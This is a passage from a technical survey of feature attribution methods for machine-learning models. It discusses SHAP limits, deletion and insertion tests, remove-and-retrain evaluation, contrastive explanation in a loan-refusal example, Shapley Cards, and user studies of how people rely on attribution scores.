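| GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth | no |
| Decision trees with a fixed maximum depth | yes, with enough sample points |

Marginal SHAP scores at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, new cases almost never share an exact value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore fit any set of new cases in tiny regions that avoid x's feature values, and still have a given set of scores at x.

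The GAM result is compatible with SHAP recovering each GAM's curves exactly, because a score gives the height of a curve at just one point. If the curve can jump anywhere, knowing that height doesn't help predict the rest. Enouen and Liu's favourable result uses whole curves, so the two papers don't conflict.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That is too strong if a reader only wants to know how this output compares with the average, which the score describes correctly. Their definition of "informative" concerns what an explanation reveals about the model's behavior on other inputs. It counts any reduction in flexibility, however small, so an "informative" explanation may still tell a reader little.

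One proposal is to add a guarantee of local stability, meaning a limit on how fast the explanation changes around the input x. This provably makes gradients informative for differentiable models whose gradients have a fixed limit. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) extends the idea to SHAP. Since SHAP scores add up to the output minus its average, they can be stable only if the output is stable too. The paper plots a patient's score for age beside those of the 50 most similar patients, which shows whether the score holds for similar patients. Such plots can still mislead if the model isn't additive.

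When features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce an equally good model that relies on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to the next. For example, if one model relies more on income and another more on wealth, a ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of the models.

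### Deletion and insertion tests

Most studies that check attribution scores remove many parts of the input instead of changing one slightly. A deletion test removes the parts in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve of recorded outputs is small. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the standard form of these tests in 2018.

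Studies of text often use two measures to test attribution scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines "comprehensiveness" as the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and "sufficiency" as the drop when only those features remain. Some studies also count completeness as evidence of faithfulness, but every complete method passes that test automatically.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales data. Removing time points in order of their scores degraded the forecast faster than removing them at random, and restoring them in that order recovered it faster. Across five random draws of the background, the gap between the two orders was 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion, with p-values below 0.001 and 0.01. This is solid evidence that the scores contain some information about the model,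 but weaker evidence that they are good scores, because random order is an easy baseline to beat.

Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared maps for networks that outline objects in images. A map made by intervening on regions did best at deletion, while a gradient-based map did best at insertion on both datasets. Maps that covered a broad area tended to score better on insertion, so the study uses insertion only as a supplementary check.

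### Tests that share a removal method with the score

Deletion tests, occlusion and Shapley methods all need a rule for removing inputs, and a test favors scores that use the same rule. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (4, 3) and the average input is (3, 0). If removing an input means setting it to zero, removing x₁ lowers f by 4 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3, so x₁ ranks first. If it means setting the input to its average, the drops are 1 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. Each ranking does better on the deletion test that uses its own rule.

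| Replacement used for the scores | Scores | Order of removal | Outputs when the test uses zeros | Outputs when the test uses averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 4 and 3 | x₁, x₂ | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 6, 3 |
| averages | 1 and 3 | x₂, x₁ | 7, 4, 0 | 7, 4, 3 |

Lower outputs are better in these tests. Scores computed with zeros do better when the test also uses zeros, and the same holds for averages. Both sets of scores are exactly right for the comparison they make, so the test result shows only which comparison the experimenter chose.

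*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. It says methods that score features by setting them to zero should, in theory, set the upper limit in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. The study instead measures how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken that advantage.

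When inputs interact, the advantage is certain only for the first removal. In the earlier example "Not bad, great cast", removal scores based on deleting words rank "bad" first, then "not", then "great". Deleting the words in that order gives outputs of −3, 3 and 0. Scores based on blanks rank them "not", "great", "bad", and deleting in that order gives 1, −2 and 0, which is lower on average. Removing "bad" has the largest effect while "not" is still there, but single removals don't measure the effect of removing both.

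A good result in a deletion test also doesn't support the inferences that Bilodeau and colleagues examine. In the quadratic example, the score passes the test perfectly but gives no indication that raising x would lower the output.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes both SHAP and pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, for crediting suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background hum, a second records only the hum, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor's readings alone contain no information about the signal, yet removing them changes the output. Crediting that sensor correctly shows that the model uses it, but both the score and the deletion test that confirms it are misleading if they are used to find which measurements are associated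 with the target.

### Removing and retraining

Deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike its training data, so the output may fall because the altered input is unusual, not because the deleted features mattered. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

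Retraining ensures that the network has been trained on altered images, but it also changes the network being tested. The earlier model reads only the first of two matching thermometers, so a correct attribution gives that thermometer all the credit. Without its readings, the retrained model learns to use the second thermometer and stays just as accurate, so the correct attribution appears to have failed. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed inputs held information unavailable elsewhere in the data, rather than whether the original model used them.

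Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each proportion of removed pixels needs its own trained network. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method always removes a bird-shaped patch from pictures of birds, the new network can learn to identify birds by the shape of the hole. A later test called ROAD addresses these problems by filling in removed pixels from their neighbours, with some noise, and skipping the retraining.

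### What current benchmarks do

Recent benchmarks mostly keep the deletion and insertion tests but vary how they remove inputs. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. *READ* (2026), which explains networks that process video, either fills the removed regions with the average of the clip or drops their tokens. It tests 14 proportions, from 1/16 to 14/16 of the input, and ranks whole frames, patches within frames, and both together. Averaging over several kinds of removal makes it harder for a method to score well just because it happens to suit one of them, but it can also hide large differences in how well a method does from one kind to another.

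Some methods now train directly on the metrics used to evaluate them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes its scores for the insertion and deletion curves, and *Learn to Rank* learns its rankings the same way. A good result on those curves then mainly shows that the optimization worked. Both papers include other tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* evaluates 1,000 images with two kinds of removal, and *Learn to Rank* adds ROAD and a comparison with object outlines. The outline comparison has the same weakness as the Pointing Game when a network relies on the background.

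Many benchmarks also include a sanity check that doesn't require removing parts of the input. The experimenter adds random noise to the network's weights and checks whether the attribution map changes. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. For comparison, *READ* includes two maps designed to fail, one that always highlights the centre and one that is random, and neither changes when the weights do. A map that passes this check depends on the weights but can still be wrong.

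A low result can come from a flawed test as well as from flawed scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this by using cases where the direction of the effect is known in advance. It studies features inside a language model rather than words in the input, but the approach would work for either. The experimenters take sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and make a copy of each with that word deleted. Deleting the only positive word should make the model's output less positive. If a test can't detect this, its low results on ordinary sentences can't be used to judge the scores. The sentences need exactly one such word because a second would maintain the sentiment after the first was deleted, which is the redundancy problem again.

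## Which question "why this output" asks, and how people use the answers

A loan applicant who asks why a bank refused them may plan to apply again or may suspect discrimination. These purposes require different information, and one set of attribution scores is unlikely to serve both.

### One refusal, five questions

Suppose the bank's model approves people who owe less than 10,000 and who also either earn at least 40,000 or live in the north of the city. It refuses everyone else. The applicant owes 15,000, earns 30,000 and lives in the south. The reference is an approved applicant who owes 5,000, earns 50,000 and lives in the north. Giving the applicant some of the reference's values has these results:

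| Values taken from the reference | Decision |
|---|---|
| none | refuse |
| debts | refuse |
| income | refuse |
| district | refuse |
| income and district | refuse |
| debts and income | approve |
| debts and district | approve |
| all three | approve |

"Why did the bank refuse?" could then mean any of five things:

| Question | Score or method that fits | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
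| What would have changed the output? | removal scores, for single inputs and for groups | no single change; debts with income, or debts with district |
| How does the difference from the reference divide? | Shapley values | debts −2/3, income −1/6, district −1/6 |
| What guaranteed the output? | sufficient reasons | debts alone, or income and district together |
| What could the applicant do to change it? | a search over changes the applicant can make | owe less than 10,000, and either earn 40,000 or move north |
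| Is the rule acceptable? | tests on many applicants, then a judgement | district decides for people with small debts and low incomes |

The Shapley values count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Debts get most of the blame because they turn approval into refusal in four of the six orders. An applicant who sees only these scores might pay off the debts, reapply and be refused again. The removal scores would give some warning of this, because all three are zero.

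Kumar and colleagues point to methods that advise people on what to do by searching for a change that leads to the desired outcome, considering only characteristics a person can alter. Copying the reference would also work, but it requires a larger change than necessary, since an income of 40,000 is enough. Someone still has to specify how hard each change is for this applicant.

The last question goes beyond the single case. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that citing a cause can explain an event even if nobody has explained the cause. The applicant's debts can therefore explain the refusal without any account of why the bank set the limit at 10,000. A person who doubts the rule wants that account. An auditor can find out whom the district condition affects by changing the district for many applicants, but whether the bank may use that condition is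 a legal and moral matter.

In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) distinguishes explanations that justify one decision from those that let people predict further decisions. He places SHAP in the first group and advises regulators to check whether that is the kind they need.

### Why this rather than that

One event can call for different explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

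In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He concludes that people always ask why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), even if they leave Q unstated.

Lipton's rule for answering such questions resembles Mill's method of difference. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. If Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why he beat Christie only if Christie took none. Lipton prefers this to David Lewis's rule, which requires a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis had said that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. But the invitation meets Lewis's requirement even if Oxford invited him too, and in that case it doesn't explain his choice.

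In the loan example, the applicant's income of 30,000 helps explain the refusal when the foil is an approved applicant from the south, who must earn at least 40,000, but not when the foil is an approved applicant from the north who also earns 30,000.

Lipton leaves open what an explanation should do when the fact and the foil differ in several relevant ways. This is nearly always the case in attribution, and the Shapley value is one rule for handling it. His account gives a good reason to state a reference, but not to prefer the Shapley value over other ways of dividing the difference.

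Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber recognize plain questions with no foil, which people ask when they are curious about how something came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks that, even if they were, traditional theories could handle them. The paper still recommends giving contrastive explanations to people affected by an algorithm's decision, partly because they are simpler to produce than a complete account of the model. Someone who wants an answer without a foil could use sufficient reasons, which need no reference.

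### Contrasts that nobody asked for

Kumar and colleagues accept that people want contrasts but argue that Shapley values supply the wrong ones. With the usual background, the values contrast the prediction with the average output, which may not be what anyone expected. In Miller's example, a student asks why she scored only 50% in an exam and isn't satisfied when her teacher replies that most students scored about 50%. If a model had set the mark and the class served as the background, her Shapley values would add up to about zero, although she probably wants to know why she didn't get 70%.

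Their second objection is that a Shapley value averages changes over every coalition, though each change is a separate contrast and people care about some contrasts much more than others. The applicant's score of −2/3 for debts combines a change of −1, when income, district or both have the reference's values, with a change of 0, when both keep the applicant's actual values.

Kumar and colleagues support this with a beetle example that Miller uses to illustrate Lipton's claim that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. In one species, either of two mutations makes the wings grow longer than normal, but only at certain temperatures. When people explain why a beetle has long wings rather than normal ones, they prefer to cite the temperature. Long wings require that temperature, but either mutation could produce them. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference "fundamentally at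 odds" with dividing the credit among all the causes.

For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline that has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature still ranks first, so the conflict is milder than they suggest. However, the refused loan has the same scores apart from the sign, and there large debts are sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

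| Case | Shapley values | Removal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long wings: temperature, first mutation, second mutation | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Refusal: debts, income, district | −2/3, −1/6, −1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |

As with EITHER and BOTH, only the removal scores show whether the leading cause was necessary.

If the beetle has only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation have equal Shapley values and equal removal scores, but Miller writes that people would still cite the temperature. They know that a different mutation could have had the same effect in other beetles, and the scores, which compare this beetle with a normal one, don't include that information.

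Miller also describes a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern. An input's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that input. For the refused loan, N is 1 for each input, so debts, income and district each have a responsibility of 1/2. The measure also distinguishes the two small models, giving each input 1/2 in EITHER and 1 in BOTH.

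Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it with a game in which teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles. It predicted the players' ratings of one another's responsibility better than a simple counterfactual rule did. The result is some evidence that people don't assign responsibility by removal scores alone, though the experiment studied teammates, not model features.

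### Choosing the contrast

Defenders of Shapley values can answer the first objection by choosing a reference that matches the foil, as Merrick and Taly recommend. Three approved applicants give three explanations of the same refusal:

| Reference | Debts | Income | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| owes 5,000, earns 50,000, lives in the north | −2/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| owes 5,000, earns 50,000, lives in the south | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
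| owes 5,000, earns 30,000, lives in the north | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

This also reduces the second problem. Inputs that match the reference drop out, so a more similar reference leaves fewer contrasts to average. Lipton, as quoted by Miller, similarly says that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories. If only one input differs, its Shapley value and removal score both equal the whole difference in the model's output. But every approved applicant differs from this one in more than one input, so some averaging remains. Kumar and colleagues add that even with a desirable reference, a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any specific action.

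A bank that wanted to hide the role of district could always use the second reference.

### The Shapley Card

Pliatsika considers an explanation underspecified without a stated purpose, so the proposed card records the purpose as well as the settings. Auditors looking for systematic bias might compare a case with the whole population, while a person seeking a better outcome might prefer a comparison with similar people. The Shapley Card has eight entries, which the bank could fill in as follows:

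| Entry | What it records | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended context | the purpose of the explanation | telling the applicant why the bank refused |
| Explicand | the case to explain | this applicant |
| Model | the model and its inputs | the approval rule, with debts, income and district |
| Target | the outcome to explain, and its scale | approval, as 1 or 0 |
| Reference | the comparison cases | one approved applicant from the north who earns 50,000 |
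| Attributes | how the inputs form features | three separate features |
| Assumptions | how absent inputs get values | all from the reference |
| Other | the approximation and its error | none; exact calculation |

Pliatsika illustrates the effect of these settings with artificial data on 28,000 people who want to audition for a survival show. Everyone with a muscle score above 100 gets a "yes", and everyone at 50 or below gets a "no". In between, all men get a "maybe", but women get one only if their height score is above 50. The case to explain is a woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47, who gets a "no".

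With the default settings, muscle is the most important feature, and gender also scores highly. But her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe", so Pliatsika changes the target to whether the output is "maybe" and takes references only from people who got that answer. Muscle now has no effect, and gender becomes the main reason. Applying the rules directly gives about −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height. Pliatsika notes that the choice of settings could affect whether someone considers the decision discriminatory.

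The example changes the target and the reference together, so it doesn't show how much each matters. For a student who got a B+ and hoped for an A−, using A− students as references determines which values replace the student's own, while the target, "gets an A−", determines which of the resulting mixtures count as a success.

Some researchers would rather standardize one method, partly because so many settings could overwhelm readers. Pliatsika replies that a standard method would also standardize the question, which may differ from the reader's, and that hiding the settings gives a false impression of objectivity. This is a convincing argument for recording the settings, but it is less clear whether lay readers would benefit from seeing them. Pliatsika calls the card a starting point and wants other formats for less technical readers, and the case studies examine how scores change but don't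 test what people understand.

The refused applicant probably doesn't need most of the card. One sentence could name the comparison: "Compared with an approved applicant from the north who earns 50,000, your debts were the main difference." It would be at least as useful to add, "Paying off your debts would not be enough for approval." This isn't on the card, and the Shapley values don't imply it. The full card would be more useful to a regulator or a lawyer, who could ask for the scores to be recalculated with a different reference.

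### What people do with the scores

Early studies gave little reason to expect users to notice such problems. Kumar and colleagues describe research by Kaur and colleagues (2020), who observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the shap package. Many didn't understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet they used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

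Managers in an office that Passi and Jackson studied in 2018 judged a model useful because its most important features matched their expectations. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In his advice to regulators, Sheh addresses the same weakness by asking whether they could say what a "bad" SHAP chart would look like.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley variants with one another and with no explanation. Of the 37 participants, five were professional fraud analysts and 25 had used Shapley explanations before. They made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud.

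For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Every variant used the same screen layout, and the order was random.

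Six of the variants use a baseline of zeros, a baseline of averages, values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, marginal absence, joint-marginal absence or conditional absence. "Search counterfactual" takes replacement values from an altered case that gets a different prediction. "Filtered conditional" takes them from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range, similar to comparing a refused applicant with approved ones.

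The results for accuracy, confidence and clarity are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds are one and a half times as high. Time is given as a multiple of the median. Accuracy, confidence and time are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Variant | Accuracy | Time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
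| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Even draws | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, and none saved time on a typical case. The baseline of zeros slowed people down by 16%, and the even draws by 11%. People were more confident with every variant, although for four of the eight the increase could be due to chance.

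Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. There is reason for concern when confidence rises but accuracy doesn't, but comparing how often people follow a wrong risk score with and without an explanation would test for this bias more directly.

The accuracy results are also imprecise. For marginal absence, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.09 for the odds ratio. If people were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, they could be right in 68% to 81% with one. The study found no benefit, but its results are consistent with moderate harm or, for some variants, a moderate benefit.

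The scores participants saw were also only estimates, produced by networks trained to imitate each variant. The network's top feature matched Kernel SHAP's in 90% of cases for the baseline of zeros, but in only 63% for conditional absence and 53% for search counterfactual. Those last two variants raised confidence the most, so some of their effect may come from the networks' errors rather than from how the variants define absence.

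The clarity ratings give little support to the usual benchmarks, because participants found the variants that did best on them confusing. The baseline of zeros did best on the deletion test, while filtered conditional did best on the insertion test and concentrated its scores on the fewest features. The result for filtered conditional also bears on the defence of chosen references, since it is the variant closest to using one. But the shared layout didn't tell participants what the comparison was. A contrast is hard to follow without knowing the reference, so repeating the experiment with the reference stated would be a good test of Pliatsika's proposal.

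### Beyond risk reviews

The participants had to judge whether a case was actually risky. Attribution scores help with that only if they reveal a mistake by the model. A reviewer who sees that a fraud score depends on an irrelevant feature might overrule the score, but doing so requires knowledge of the subject. Only 10% to 38% of participants, depending on the dataset, claimed such knowledge. Experts might benefit more, but five professional analysts are too few to show whether they do.

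We also learn little from the study about the refused applicant, who already knows the decision and wants to contest it or do better next time. The study doesn't cover engineers looking for faults in a model either. A useful test for them would count how many planted faults they find with and without the scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that results may differ for images and text, and that their experiment couldn't capture how people learn to use explanations over time. Practice made reviews faster, but the study didn't test whether it also made people better at recognizing a misleading explanation.
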